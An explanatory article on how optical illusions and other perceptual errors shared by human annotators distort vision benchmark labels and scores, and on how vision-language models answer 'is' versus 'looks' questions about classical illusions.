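# Evaluating AI Vision When Human Judges Make the Same Perceptual Errors

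## What a benchmark label records, and how shared errors distort the score

Computer vision is the branch of artificial intelligence that interprets images. Researchers measure progress in it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of images, each paired with a question and an answer that counts as correct. That answer is called the *ground truth*, whatever its source. A model's score is the share of its answers that match the ground truth.

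Benchmark labels usually come from annotators, the people who label data for training or testing a model. They look at a picture and report what it shows. This works for most pictures, because people are very good at telling a cat from a car. But human sight has regular faults, and some images lead nearly everyone to the same wrong answer. When the label records that answer, a model that makes the same mistake is marked correct, and a model that answers correctly is marked wrong. The same thing can happen wherever a person judges a model's work, which is one reason for research on scalable oversight, meaning methods that let people judge AI work they could not reliably judge unaided.

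### From votes to ground truth

ImageNet, for example, is a large collection of photographs sorted by the object they show. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to vote on candidate images, and added an image to a category only if it received "a convincing majority of the votes". The number of voters needed depended on the category, and might be five for "Burmese cat" but far fewer for "cat".

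*From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) points out that ImageNet's annotators validated a proposed label for each image instead of naming the object themselves. The dataset included only images with a high *selection frequency*, which is the fraction of workers who accept an image as belonging to its target category. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) repeated the voting with at least ten workers per image and found an average selection frequency of 0.71 for ImageNet's original validation set.

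This filter removes pictures that people find hard to recognise, but not pictures that they confidently misread. If nine in ten workers accept the wrong label for an image, its selection frequency is 0.9, which is well above the average, and the image counts as one of the cleaner ones in the set by the filter's standard.

Asking more people to check the labels may not help either. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) includes an ImageNet photograph labeled "tick" that a model confidently classified as "scorpion". Human checkers could choose either name, both or neither, and they got it wrong. The animal is a camel spider, an arachnid that is neither a tick nor a true scorpion. The checkers' pay assumed about five seconds per image, so they may have rushed, and a zoologist would presumably have corrected the label. Expertise helps less with an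 optical illusion, because someone who knows that two lines are equal still sees one as longer.

### Two answers to one picture

In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two red circles are the same size, but the one surrounded by small black circles looks bigger than the one surrounded by large black circles. "Which red circle is bigger?" and "Which red circle appears bigger?" therefore have different correct answers. The *physical answer* is what is true of the image or scene (the circles are equal), while the *appearance answer* is how it looks to people (one circle seems bigger).

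Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features*, criticised earlier illusion tests for not telling the model whether to report actual or apparent features. They also noticed an ambiguity in pictures of three-dimensional scenes. Suppose several cars stand along a receding road and all take up the same area on the page. If asked which car is largest, a model could reasonably answer that they are all the same size, since that is true of the image. It could also name the farthest car, since a distant object must be larger than a near one to fill as much of the view. An earlier benchmark accepted only the first answer.

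Sometimes the answer that matches appearance is the useful one. A person who asks an assistant about "the larger red circle" means the one that looks larger. *Illusions in Humans and AI* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes work by Kubota and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to match human responses to illusions rather than physical measurements. The networks came close to human judgements and in some cases showed a stronger illusion than people do. This is a success if the aim is to predict what people will see, but not if the aim is to measure lengths and shades.

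Current models can give either the physically correct answer or the illusion answer, depending on the question. Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, showed 25 classical illusions to vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and answer in text. Claude Sonnet 5.5, with its reasoning mode on, gave the illusion answer in under 1% of cases when asked about physical fact. It gave the illusion answer in 87% of cases when asked how the picture looked, even though the prompt had just stated the truth. The same model could therefore score very high or very low on the same pictures, depending on whether the question uses "is" or "looks" and which answer the benchmark's builders recorded as correct.

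### Illusions, ambiguous images and adversarial images

An illusion, as the term is used here, has one true answer that most people get wrong. Yang and colleagues define it as a mismatch between the physical properties of a stimulus and the way people perceive it. The physical answer is often easy to establish with a ruler or from the code that drew the figure.

An ambiguous image supports two or more valid readings. The standard example is the drawing that can be seen equally well as a duck or a rabbit. Watanabe left such figures out of the experiment because they have no single correct answer, and measuring them would not provide one. Ordinary photographs can also have more than one correct answer. If a picture of a desk shows a keyboard and a cup, and the benchmark's only label is "keyboard", a model that answers "cup" is marked wrong even though the cup is there.

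An adversarial image is one that somebody has deliberately altered, often slightly, to make a classifier give a wrong answer. Yang and colleagues reproduce a case in which changes too small for a person to notice made a captioning model describe two bears as "two sheep in a field". The correct label is still that of the original picture, and people normally still recognise what it shows, so human labels are reliable unless the alteration also misleads people. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, studies the reverse case, in which the model *keeps* its correct label after a large, obvious alteration, although a person would struggle to recognise anything. On CIFAR-10, a set of very small photographs, the attacked model stayed at 100% accuracy while a separately trained network, standing in for a human viewer, fell to 48.5%. A pilot with five people gave results in the same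 direction. The labels for such images have to come from the unaltered originals, because new human votes would be unreliable.

A nine-to-one vote could come from an illusion that only one annotator saw through, an ambiguous figure with one common and one rare reading, or an easy picture that one careless annotator mislabeled. Distinguishing these cases requires information beyond the vote count.

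### What voting removes and what it leaves

Annotators make mistakes, so dataset builders collect several labels per image and merge them. Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift*, describe the usual rule: the label with the most votes wins. The rule works well if annotators err independently of one another. Suppose five of them answer a two-option question and each is right 70% of the time. The majority is right when at least three are right, and the probability of that is

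10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.17 ≈ 0.84.

Five mediocre annotators together are right 84% of the time. Eleven would reach 92%, and the figure climbs towards 100% as the group grows.

If the same five people label an image with an illusion that fools each of them 90% of the time, the same calculation, with 0.9 in place of 0.7, gives a 99% probability that the majority is wrong. With eleven annotators, it is 99.97%. Adding annotators makes the wrong label more likely, and their near-unanimity looks like a sign that the label is good.

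*Odds Law* (2026) states the general result as a theorem. Let S be everything the voters have in common on an item, such as their training or the image they see, and let p(S) be the chance that any one voter is right given S. As the number of voters grows, the probability that the majority is wrong tends to the probability that p(S) is below one half. Suppose 50 of 1,000 images carry the 90% illusion, and annotators are right 70% of the time on the rest. Five annotators per image would produce about 205 wrong labels, and eleven would produce about 124. With an unlimited number of annotators, only the 50 illusion images would still be labeled wrong.

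Shinozaki and colleagues found evidence of this pattern in people. They asked 52 participants questions about illusions and took the most frequent response to each as the human answer. For the physical questions, they explicitly told participants to ignore how the figure appeared. The human answer was still physically wrong on 37.5% of the illusion images, often those involving colour. These participants knew that appearance might mislead them, unlike annotators on an ordinary labelling job.

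Panels of models have the same weakness. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a multiple-choice legal test, so the errors are not perceptual, but it measures the effect cleanly. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models reached 84.3% accuracy, below the best single model at 90.5%, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions.

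Agreement among judges may therefore mean that the label is right or that the judges share a bias. *JABER* (2026), a method for checking labels that people and language models produce together, allows for both explanations as judgements come in. Other approaches keep the full distribution of votes as a soft label or weight annotators by their estimated reliability, but a nine-to-one vote for the wrong answer makes it hard for any of them to recover the right one.

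### How the ranking reverses

Suppose that 950 of those 1,000 images are labeled correctly and the labels on the other 50 follow the illusion. The benchmark's questions call for physical answers. The table compares four test-takers.

| Test-taker | Score against the labels | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model that shares the illusion and is otherwise perfect | 100% | 95% |
| Typical person: fooled on 90% of the illusions, otherwise perfect | 99.5% | 95.5% |
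| Model that shares the illusion and errs on 2% of the other images | 98.1% | 93.1% |
| Model that is always right | 95% | 100% |

The model that makes no errors ranks last, below even a model that is wrong about 69 images (50 illusions and 19 ordinary pictures).

Only images with a wrong human label contribute to the gap between the two columns. The benchmark score equals true accuracy, plus the share of images on which the model repeats the label's error, minus the share on which the label is wrong and the model is right. Athreya and Malladi (2026) derive this rule in *More Accurate, Less Human* for the relation between accuracy and agreement with people. If the label is wrong and the model makes a different error, both measures count the model's answer as wrong and the gap does not change.

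The 5% figure is invented, and the effect of such a share depends on how good the models are. Fifty bad labels in a thousand are a minor problem if the leading models score around 60%, but they decide the ranking when scores are near the top of the scale. Only 950 of the labels are right, so a model can score above 95% only by reproducing human errors, and a score of 97% requires at least 20 of them. An increase from 95% to 97% could therefore be entirely a loss of accuracy, even though the leaderboard would show it as progress.

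The same labels also distort the human baseline, the score that people get on the benchmark and that a model must beat to be called superhuman. In the table, the typical person scores 99.5%. The perfect model scores 4.5 points lower and looks subhuman. The model that falls for every illusion scores 100% and looks superhuman, although its true accuracy is half a point lower than the person's. Both comparisons are reversed because the people who labeled the images and the people who set the baseline make the same mistakes.

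In some tests, the human score follows largely from how the correct answers are defined. Shinozaki and colleagues report no human errors on appearance questions because they had excluded images that failed to produce the intended appearance for most participants. That is a sensible way to define an appearance answer, but the resulting 100% doesn't measure human skill. Athreya and Malladi use a task in which people pick the odd one out of three objects, and the correct answer is the choice most people made. When retested, people match that choice only 86.3% of the time, so Athreya and Malladi treat any agreement above that level as meaningless.

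A human baseline means more when the correct answers don't come from people judging the same images. Athreya and Malladi also showed models black silhouettes of objects and scored the answers against the class of the original object. Ten human observers averaged 71.9% on the same task, and 34 of the 45 models did better. Because the labels didn't come from a vote on what the silhouettes looked like, a model could get credit for being right where most people were wrong.

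### Error consistency

How often do people and models actually make the same mistakes? Accuracy cannot answer that, since two observers at 80% might fail on the same images or on entirely different ones. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure called error consistency, using a statistic known as Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

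Observed agreement is the share of images that two observers both get right or both get wrong. Expected agreement is the share that independent observers with the same accuracies would reach. If each is right on 80% of images, expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If observed agreement is 0.92, κ is (0.92 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.75. A κ of 0 means that their errors overlap no more than chance would predict, 1 means that they fail on exactly the same images, and a negative value means that their errors overlap less than chance would predict.

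κ is easier to interpret when two observers are equally accurate. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that it is then the probability that one observer copies the other's response instead of answering independently. For example, κ would be 0.75 if a model copied a person on three images out of four.

When a human judge shares a model's errors, the two agree more often, so the check looks more reassuring even though it catches fewer mistakes. Suppose a model and a judge each answer 80 of 100 two-option questions correctly. If their errors are independent, they agree on 68 questions, and the judge catches 16 of the model's 20 mistakes because the judge is also wrong on only 4 of them. At κ = 0.75, they agree on 92 questions, but the judge is wrong on 16 of the 20 mistakes and catches only 4.

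These calculations require correct answers that are independent of the judges, because κ can't detect shared errors when the judges' own answers are the labels. In the example of 1,000 images, the judges' majority and the model that shares their illusion are both right on 950 and wrong on the same 50 when scored against the physical answers, so κ is 1. When scored against the majority's answers, both are right on every image, so expected agreement is 1 and κ is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. If the always-right model is compared with the majority using those same labels, κ is exactly 0, because, as Klein and colleagues show, κ is always 0 when just one of the two observers has a perfect record.

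The published studies mostly avoid this problem by degrading an image whose content is already known. In the model-vs-human benchmark, for instance, people view ImageNet photographs distorted with noise, blur-like filters and other effects, each for a fifth of a second. The correct answer is the label of the clear photograph, which doesn't depend on what people report about the distorted version, although a mistake in the original label would remain.

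In 2020 Geirhos and colleagues found κ close to zero between people and the image-recognition networks of the time on two of their experiments, but it has risen a good deal since. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) report in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* that, on the model-vs-human benchmark, κ averages 0.43 between two people, and the previous best between a model and people was 0.31. They raised an existing model from 0.28 to 0.37 just by blurring its input, and a filter they optimised for the purpose reached 0.38. Blurring also cut the model's accuracy from 78% to 72%, the human average, so the model became more like people partly by making more errors.

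The newest figures for silhouettes are higher. Athreya and Malladi report a human–human κ of 0.489. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.589, GPT-5.4 0.536 and GPT-5.5 0.510, all with better-than-human accuracy. But 30 of the 34 models that beat people on accuracy scored below the human–human value, and later releases were not reliably closer to it. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scored 0.389. The test has only 80 images, so these differences call for some caution. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials. When they recomputed older results with confidence intervals, the gap between people and machines remained, but many of the reported differences between individual models were not statistically significant. It seems fair to conclude that some current models share human errors about as much as people share each other's on this one task, but it would be rash to conclude that Opus 4.6 errs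 more like a person than people do.

A low κ is also easy to misread, because a very accurate model makes few errors and so shares few with humans. Wolff and colleagues show that κ must approach 0 as a model's accuracy approaches 100%, however the model works. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) attributes part of the low human–model values in earlier work to differences in accuracy.

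Finally, κ measures only whether two observers fail on the same images, not whether they give the same wrong answer. With sixteen categories to choose from, one may have answered "dog" and the other "oven", and the second answer would not match a label based on the first. Shared errors distort a benchmark score only when observers choose the same wrong category. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds misclassification agreement, which measures how often two observers do this when both are wrong. People often do under moderate distortion. The paper uses the term "false leads" for distortions that hide the true object and suggest a particular wrong one. Some of these also mislead models, though in most comparisons people shared errors with each other more than with any model. The models in that study were older than the ones in the silhouette test.

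## Drawn optical illusions shown to vision-language models

Drawn illusions are the easiest case of a shared error to study because any image editor can measure the correct answer, such as the length of a line or the exact shade of a pixel.

Tests of vision-language models often use two drawn illusions. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines have the same length, but the fins on one fold back over the line like arrowheads and those on the other open outwards. The line with the open fins looks longer. In the checker shadow illusion, which the vision scientist Edward Adelson published in 1995, a cylinder casts a shadow across a checkerboard. A dark square outside the shadow (A) and a light square inside it (B) have the same pixel values, yet most people see A as darker.

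The *inducer* is the part of a drawing that causes the error: the fins in the Müller-Lyer figure, and the shadow and neighbouring squares in the other. A *control image* is the same drawing without the inducer. Tests need control images because a model that can't compare two bare lines will also get the Müller-Lyer figure wrong, for reasons unrelated to the illusion.

### The early tests

The first tests differed in which answer they counted as correct. Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Visual Illusions in Language*, introduced GVIL, a benchmark that counts an answer as correct if it matches how the image looks to people. Their argument, like the example of "the larger red circle", is based on how people refer to things in conversation. Two people looking at the checker shadow will both take "the darker square" to mean A, but a machine that compared the pixels would find the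 two squares equally dark.

One GVIL task tests whether a model judges two objects to be the same colour or size in two pictures, one with an inducer and one without. Answering "same" for the plain picture and "different" for the illusion counts as human-like, while answering "same" for both counts as free of the illusion. Across twelve models, 15.6% of results were human-like and 35.4% were illusion-free. In the other 49%, the models got even the plain picture wrong or gave a nonsensical answer, so the test measured basic visual ability as much as susceptibility to illusions.

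The models matched human perception more often when they had to draw a box around "the smaller orange ball" in a picture where both balls were the same size. The best model chose the ball that people would choose in 44.5% of cases, compared with at most 14% on the tasks that asked for an answer in words. Larger models tended to be more human-like, although each correlation is based on only four sizes of one model. The labels for what people would see are also less certain than the labels for what is physically there, because Zhang and colleagues checked them within their own team and didn't test whether anyone else saw the illusions.

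*HallusionBench* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) judges answers by what is physically in the picture. The benchmark has 1,129 yes/no questions about charts, maps, videos and other material. Half of its 144 illusion questions concern edited pictures, such as one in which two circles that were originally the same size now differ. GPT-4V, the strongest model tested, could name the famous illusions but often gave the textbook answer to the edited versions. Over the whole benchmark, it answered about 80% of the easy questions correctly but only 38% of those about edited images, no better than random guessing.

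Guan and colleagues attributed an error to memory when a model answered correctly about the original image and then gave the same answer about the edited one. That is a reasonable guess, but a model that failed to notice the edit would give the same answers.

Ullman (2024), in *The Illusion-Illusion*, made the edited pictures the main test. An "illusion-illusion" resembles a famous illusion but isn't one, such as Müller-Lyer arrows with shafts of plainly different lengths, or an ordinary duck in the style of the duck-rabbit. Ullman drew look-alikes for ten illusions and showed them to eight models. GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini Pro were the best at recognising real illusions, but they also described most of the look-alikes as illusions. When the prompt began with "In the following visual illusion", they described all or nearly all of the look-alikes that way. They also reported illusions in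 some of the simple drawings Ullman intended as controls.

A person who knows the checker shadow might make this mistake at a glance, as Ullman concedes, but would correct it on a closer look. The models' mistakes therefore cast doubt on their correct answers, because a model that outputs "the lines look different but are equal" for every pair of lines with fins will be right about the real Müller-Lyer figure without comparing them.

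### Perceiving or remembering

Shinozaki and colleagues asked four models and human participants about both the actual and the apparent features of each image. Their dataset contains 28 genuine illusions, 28 "fake" ones that work like Ullman's look-alikes, and 56 control images. GPT-4o answered both questions correctly for 75% of the genuine illusions and Claude 3.5 for 61%, compared with 62.5% for the most common human answers.

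The fake illusions reversed that result. For each model, Shinozaki and colleagues counted only the fake illusions whose genuine counterparts it had answered perfectly. GPT-4o got both questions right on 14% of these and Claude 3.5 on none, while the common human answers were always right. The models' usual mistake was to say that two circles were actually the same size when one was larger.

GPT-4o's score rose from 14% to 52% when the surrounding circles were removed, which suggests that the familiar layout had triggered the textbook answer. Claude 3.5 reached only 12%. Recognizing a famous figure can't explain most of its failures, since it also failed when little of the figure was left. It may have tended to call two similar shapes equal.

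Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, examined the same problem on a larger scale. They drew 870 original images based on 27 classical illusions, then altered each at ten strengths so that the correct answer flipped, for instance by making equal lines unequal. They also made control versions of both the original and altered images. Each image came with two opposite questions, such as whether the lines are the same and whether they are different, and a model had to get both right. The table covers four of the fifteen models and gives the percentage of question pairs each answered correctly.

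| Model | Original illusion | Changed illusion | Average of the two | Original control | Changed control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.7 | 4.5 | 48.1 | 96.6 | 52.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.5 | 20.9 | 48.2 | 92.1 | 50.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.9 | 27.6 | 47.7 | 89.0 | 49.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.5 | 50.7 | 48.1 | 83.8 | 61.6 |

The averages are almost identical, but the models behave very differently. GPT-5 got nearly all the original illusions right and nearly all the changed ones wrong. A program could do the same without looking at the picture, because the correct answer for 25 of the 27 original illusions is "yes, they are equal" or its equivalent for straight, parallel or aligned lines. Always giving that answer would score about 93% on the originals if every illusion counted equally.

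To separate memory from poor perception, Sun and colleagues divide the drop in accuracy on the illusions by the drop on the controls. GPT-5's accuracy fell by 87.3 points on the illusions and 44.3 on the controls, a ratio of 1.97. Claude Opus 4.1 had a ratio of 1.01, so the inducers added almost nothing to its drop. Several small models had ratios far below 1 and seemed mainly to have trouble perceiving the images. Memory can explain only part of GPT-5's errors, because the model also missed about half of the real differences in the controls, which had no famous figure to recognise.

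Still, the inducers clearly mattered. GPT-5's accuracy on changed illusions stayed between 0 and 5% as the change grew, even at strengths that people detect about 95% of the time. Measuring aids (grids and alignment marks) should make both kinds of image easier, but on size illusions they raised average accuracy on the originals by 6.2 points and lowered it on the changed images by 6.9.

Sun and colleagues prompted the models to set aside what they knew and judge only by the image. On size illusions, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 2% to 66% on changed images but fell from 98% to 14% on the originals. They conclude that the model switched from recalling the answer to judging from the image.

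If so, GPT-5 apparently saw the illusion when it looked. With the same prompt, it still got every original control right, so it wasn't simply calling everything unequal. It misjudged equal shapes when the inducers were present, as a person would. But the prompt asked the model to answer from what it could "directly perceive", and GPT-5 may have taken that as a request to describe how the figure looked.

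### Eight ways of asking about the same picture

Watanabe designed the November 2026 experiment to remove that ambiguity. Watanabe drew 25 classical illusions with new colours, sizes and layouts, in three versions. The normal version is the illusion. The reversed version changes the inducers so that they favour the other answer, for example by swapping the fins between the two Müller-Lyer lines. The control version has no inducers. Each version of each illusion was drawn four times, giving 300 images.

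Each image came with the same question at eight levels of instruction:

| Level | What the prompt adds | What it asks about the lines |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | A false statement that the line which looks shorter is slightly longer | Which looks longer |
| 0 | Nothing | Which looks longer |
| 1 | A warning not to be fooled by appearances | Which looks longer |
| 2 | Nothing | Which is actually longer |
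| 3 | That the figure is an illusion | Which looks longer |
| 4 | What kind of illusion it is | Which looks longer |
| 5 | The name of the illusion | Which looks longer |
| 6 | The truth, that the lines are equal | Which looks longer |

Watanabe wrote three phrasings for each level and asked every question 16 times. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 each answered with reasoning mode ("thinking") off and on, which gives 300 × 8 × 3 × 16 × 4 = 460,800 answers.

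A simple count of illusion answers could mislead in two ways. A model might favour the word "top" whatever the picture shows, and it would then seem to have an illusion whenever the top line was the one that looks longer. Thirteen of the illusions ask for a choice between two sides, and for these Watanabe uses a direction measure:

D = answers naming the illusion side / answers naming either side

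The measure, D, pools the normal and reversed images and ignores "same" answers. If a model answers "top" every time on 100 normal and 100 reversed images, its D is 0.5, because the illusion side is the top line in the normal images and the bottom line in the reversed ones, and 100 of its 200 answers name that side. A model whose answers follow the fins switches from "top" to "bottom" when the fins are reversed, so its D is 1.

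The other twelve illusions have yes/no questions, such as whether a still pattern seems to move. Reversing the inducers doesn't change the expected answer here, so Watanabe compares with the control images instead:

Δ = share of illusion answers on normal and reversed images − share on control images

This *stimulus effect* guards against the second problem, recognition. If a model outputs "it moves" for every picture that resembles a famous motion illusion, it will do the same for the control, and Δ will be 0.

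The main results were:

| Model and setting | Illusion answers when asked what is true (level 2) | Illusion answers after being told the truth (level 6) | D at level 6 | Illusions with a stimulus-driven effect at level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5, thinking off | 13% | 71% | 0.55 | 6 of 25 |
| Haiku 5.5, thinking on | 3% | 81% | 0.77 | 14 of 25 |
| Sonnet 5.5, thinking off | 0.4% | 89% | 0.81 | 13 of 25 |
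| Sonnet 5.5, thinking on | 0.6% | 87% | 0.85 | 16 of 25 |

Like Sonnet, Haiku answers differently when asked about the facts of the figure than when asked how it looks, though the difference is smaller. Telling the models that the figure was an illusion, or naming the illusion, didn't reduce the illusion answers to questions about how it looks. Only the warning "don't be fooled" had any effect on those answers, probably because it sounds like a request for what is physically true.

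The raw percentages need checking against the last two columns. Haiku without thinking gave the illusion answer 71% of the time, but its D was close to 0.5, so when it picked a side, the inducers had little influence on which one. Sonnet's D was 1.00 for the Müller-Lyer lines, the Ebbinghaus circles and the checker shadow. On the yes/no figures, its average stimulus effect with thinking on was much weaker, at 0.33, and varied widely. The Hering illusion, in which straight lines look bowed against a fan of spokes, had an effect of 0.89 after the truth was stated, while several others had none.

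For five figures, the models gave the illusion answer to the control images as well. Four of these are yes/no figures: the Fraser spiral, the Pinna–Brelstaff rings, the Ouchi pattern and the Kanizsa triangle. In the Kanizsa figure, three notched discs normally suggest a triangle that isn't drawn. Watanabe turned the notches outwards, which removes the triangle, but the models still reported one in at least 90% of cases. In a check before the main run, summaries of the models' thinking began with the name of the illusion and its typical answer.

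The fifth figure, the rotating snakes, is a still pattern of coloured rings that seem to turn. Both models described the control version as turning too. But Sonnet with thinking on gave the direction people would see in the real illusion, with a D of 0.99, while Haiku's choice of direction was no better than chance. Recognition could explain Haiku's answers, but it less easily explains Sonnet's, because the direction depends on the order of light and dark patches and not on the figure's general look.

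Sonnet's responses to false statements give some further evidence that the images affect its answers. On control images, Sonnet usually named the line that the prompt falsely called longer. On the illusions, it mostly named the line that looks longer to people, even though the prompt called the other line longer.

Watanabe collected no human data and took the expected answers from the research literature, but those answers don't always hold for new drawings. When Shinozaki and colleagues drew a version of the Ponzo illusion, a well-known figure with two equal lines, only 28.9% of their participants saw the lines as different. Both of Watanabe's models come from one developer, Anthropic. Asking "Even so, which line looks longer?" after stating the truth also nudges a model away from answering "same". D accounts for that nudge when the answer is a side, but the 71% to 89% figures don't.

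When models are asked about physical fact, "same" is both the right answer to most of these illusions and the textbook answer, so a correct response doesn't show whether they measured the lines or remembered that such lines are equal. Watanabe included images with a real 10% difference, and three of the four settings identified the larger side at least 99% of the time, but these control images had no inducers. GPT-5 failed on Sun and colleagues' changed illusions, which combine the inducers with a real difference. Until someone tests the newer Claude models on such images, their near-perfect answers about physical fact show only that they know which answer is expected.

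### An unfamiliar illusion

A figure that no model has memorized would help fill that gap. *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion* (Watanabe, Ueda and colleagues, 2026) uses a little-known figure in which a short sloping line sits inside a circle at the lower left and eleven dots run down the right edge. The task is to say which dot the line would hit if extended, and the correct answer is the top one. None of the four models asked to name the figure could do so in 80 attempts, although the commercial ones easily named the Müller-Lyer illusion.

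Only 6 of 131 people chose the top dot, which was correct, and the average answer was between the fourth and fifth dots. Five models, including GPT-5.5 Instant and Gemini 3.5 Flash, were at least as far off on average and chose the correct dot in 2 of 299 trials. People and models made these errors even though the question was about geometry rather than appearance, so wording a question in physical terms doesn't guarantee a physically correct answer.

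Watanabe and colleagues then looked inside one of the models, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, whose weights are public. A VLM has an encoder that turns the picture into numbers and a language model that turns those numbers into an answer. The encoder's output contained the information needed to find the correct dot, but the model didn't use it. A simple formula fitted to that output located the correct dot to within about 0.7 of a dot on average, while the model's own answers were off by more than four.

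They also checked which digit the language model favoured at each of its 64 layers. It favoured the correct "1" in the middle layers and "5" in the late ones. Naming the illusion, asking the model to ignore prior knowledge and making it reason about the image step by step did not help. Neither did 390 different introductions, some of which told it to answer as a sniper or an octopus. The model came close to the top dot only when it was given the answer.

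The experiment shows that models and people can get the same physical question wrong, but not that they do so for the same reason. The correct dot is at the top of the column, so every wrong answer lies below it, in the same direction as the human error. A model that guessed near the middle would name the fifth or sixth dot, which is about what Qwen did. The digit "1" in the middle layers may also be a common default rather than a correct measurement. Watanabe and colleagues recommend repeating the test with the correct dot in the middle of the column, and that version would be much more informative.

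### Where the illusion answers come from

There are three main explanations for why a model gives the illusion answer, and more than one may be true.

The first explanation is that anything that learns from ordinary images picks up the same habits as human sight. The best evidence comes from networks trained without text. In *Illusory Motion Reproduced by Deep Neural Networks Trained for Prediction*, Watanabe, Kitaoka and colleagues (2018) trained PredNet, a network that learns to predict the next frame of a video, on about five hours of footage from cameras on the caps of visitors to Disney World. They then gave it 20 identical frames of the rotating snakes illusion. In the frames it predicted next, the rings turned in the direction that people see. The predictions showed no such rotation for a near-identical pattern that looks still to people.

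In *Motion illusion-like patterns extracted from photo and art images*, Kobayashi, Kitaoka and colleagues (2022) extended the test to 1,500 images and found that such networks clearly separated motion illusions from ordinary paintings and photographs.

Researchers have done similar work with Benham's top, a black-and-white disc on which people see faint colours when it spins. The National Institute for Basic Biology's *Why Do We See Colors in a Black-and-White Top?* (2026) describes a prediction network that also produced faint colours. Changing the colours of the moving objects in its training videos changed the colours it produced, which comes close to showing directly that the illusion was learned. According to Nautilus' *AI Can See Optical Illusions* (2026), the colours also changed as they do for people when the researchers moved the arcs on the disc or reversed its spin.

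However, the rotating-snakes result proved unreliable. Kirubeswaran and Storrs (2023), in *Inconsistent illusory motion in predictive coding deep neural networks*, reproduced it with a network that the original team had trained. They then trained ten more networks with the same design on the same videos, starting from different random values. Only some of these predicted the rotation. None predicted it for a grey version of the snakes, which people do see turning, and training on grey videos didn't change this.

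The illusion may not require learned prediction. *The Rotating Snakes Illusion Is a Straightforward Consequence of Nonlinearity* (Bach and Atala-Gérard, 2020) reproduces it with a simple model of standard motion detectors whose response levels off when the signal is strong. A network can acquire something like an illusion from images alone, but a match on one figure is weak evidence that it works like human sight. These networks also differ greatly from the VLMs in the other experiments.

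The second explanation is that VLMs recognise famous figures and repeat what people have written about them. This fits GPT-5's failures on changed illusions and the results for the look-alikes used by Ullman and by Shinozaki and colleagues and for the five control figures in Watanabe's experiment. It doesn't easily explain why Sonnet's answers switched sides when the inducers did, unless the model has also learned which arrangement favours which side. It could have, since the rule for the Müller-Lyer figure can be stated in one sentence.

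The third explanation is that VLMs have learned general patterns in how people describe what they see. Captions and labels record appearances, so a model trained on enough of them could learn that a grey patch in a shadow gets called "light", even if its training data didn't include the checker shadow. Zhang and colleagues suggested something similar to explain why larger models gave more human-like answers. Unlike recognition, this explanation predicts human-like errors on unfamiliar figures, so the experiment with the eleven dots could matter a great deal if a better version gave the same result.

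Watanabe's data can't distinguish this explanation from a perceptual effect like the human one, and neither can the fact that the illusion persists when the truth is known. People still see the Müller-Lyer lines as unequal after measuring them because knowledge doesn't reach that part of vision. But a model that has been told the truth may still answer "the top one looks longer" simply because that correctly describes how the lines look.

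### Which answer should score

The same reply would count as correct on some tests in this section and incorrect on others. Suppose a model is shown the original Ebbinghaus figure, in which the two central circles are the same size.

| Test | Reply: "They are the same size" | Reply: "The left one is bigger" |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues (GVIL) | Not human-like | Human-like |
| Guan and colleagues (HallusionBench) | Correct | Wrong |
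| Ullman | 0 | 1 |
| Shinozaki and colleagues, question about actual size | Correct | Wrong |
| Shinozaki and colleagues, question about apparent size | Wrong | Correct |
| Sun and colleagues | Correct | Wrong |

Ullman also gives credit to a model that says the left circle looks bigger but is actually the same size, which is arguably the best answer.

The case for the physical answer is strongest when someone will act on a measurement. Watanabe and colleagues mention medicine and manufacturing, and they warned in a 2018 paper that a misperception could be a fatal mistake in some applications. Ullman similarly argues that we might not want self-driving cars to fill in missing shapes wrongly just because people do.

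One argument for models that see as people do is that it helps them communicate with people, as in the example of "the darker square". Another is scientific, since a model that reproduces human errors may help to explain them. The scientific argument seems sound, but only for models built or studied for that purpose. The communication argument is weaker than it first appears. As Shinozaki and colleagues note, a machine can understand which circle a person means without being susceptible to the illusion, as long as it knows how the circles look to people. An assistant needs to predict the human answer, and it can do that while still reporting the correct length when asked.

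The dispute is therefore largely about whether the question uses "is" or "looks", and a benchmark should reward the answer that fits its wording. GVIL's first task is hard to defend by this standard because the question is whether two objects *are* the same colour, yet "different" counts as the human-like answer. A question about appearance also needs its own ground truth, which can only come from people who have looked at that particular drawing.

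The changed illusions show that a good test needs more than clear wording. A model can get full marks on a benchmark of only classical figures by always answering "they are equal", so the benchmark needs to include versions that keep the inducers but make the objects actually differ. It should also score the two kinds separately, because the average hid the important differences between them in Sun and colleagues' results.

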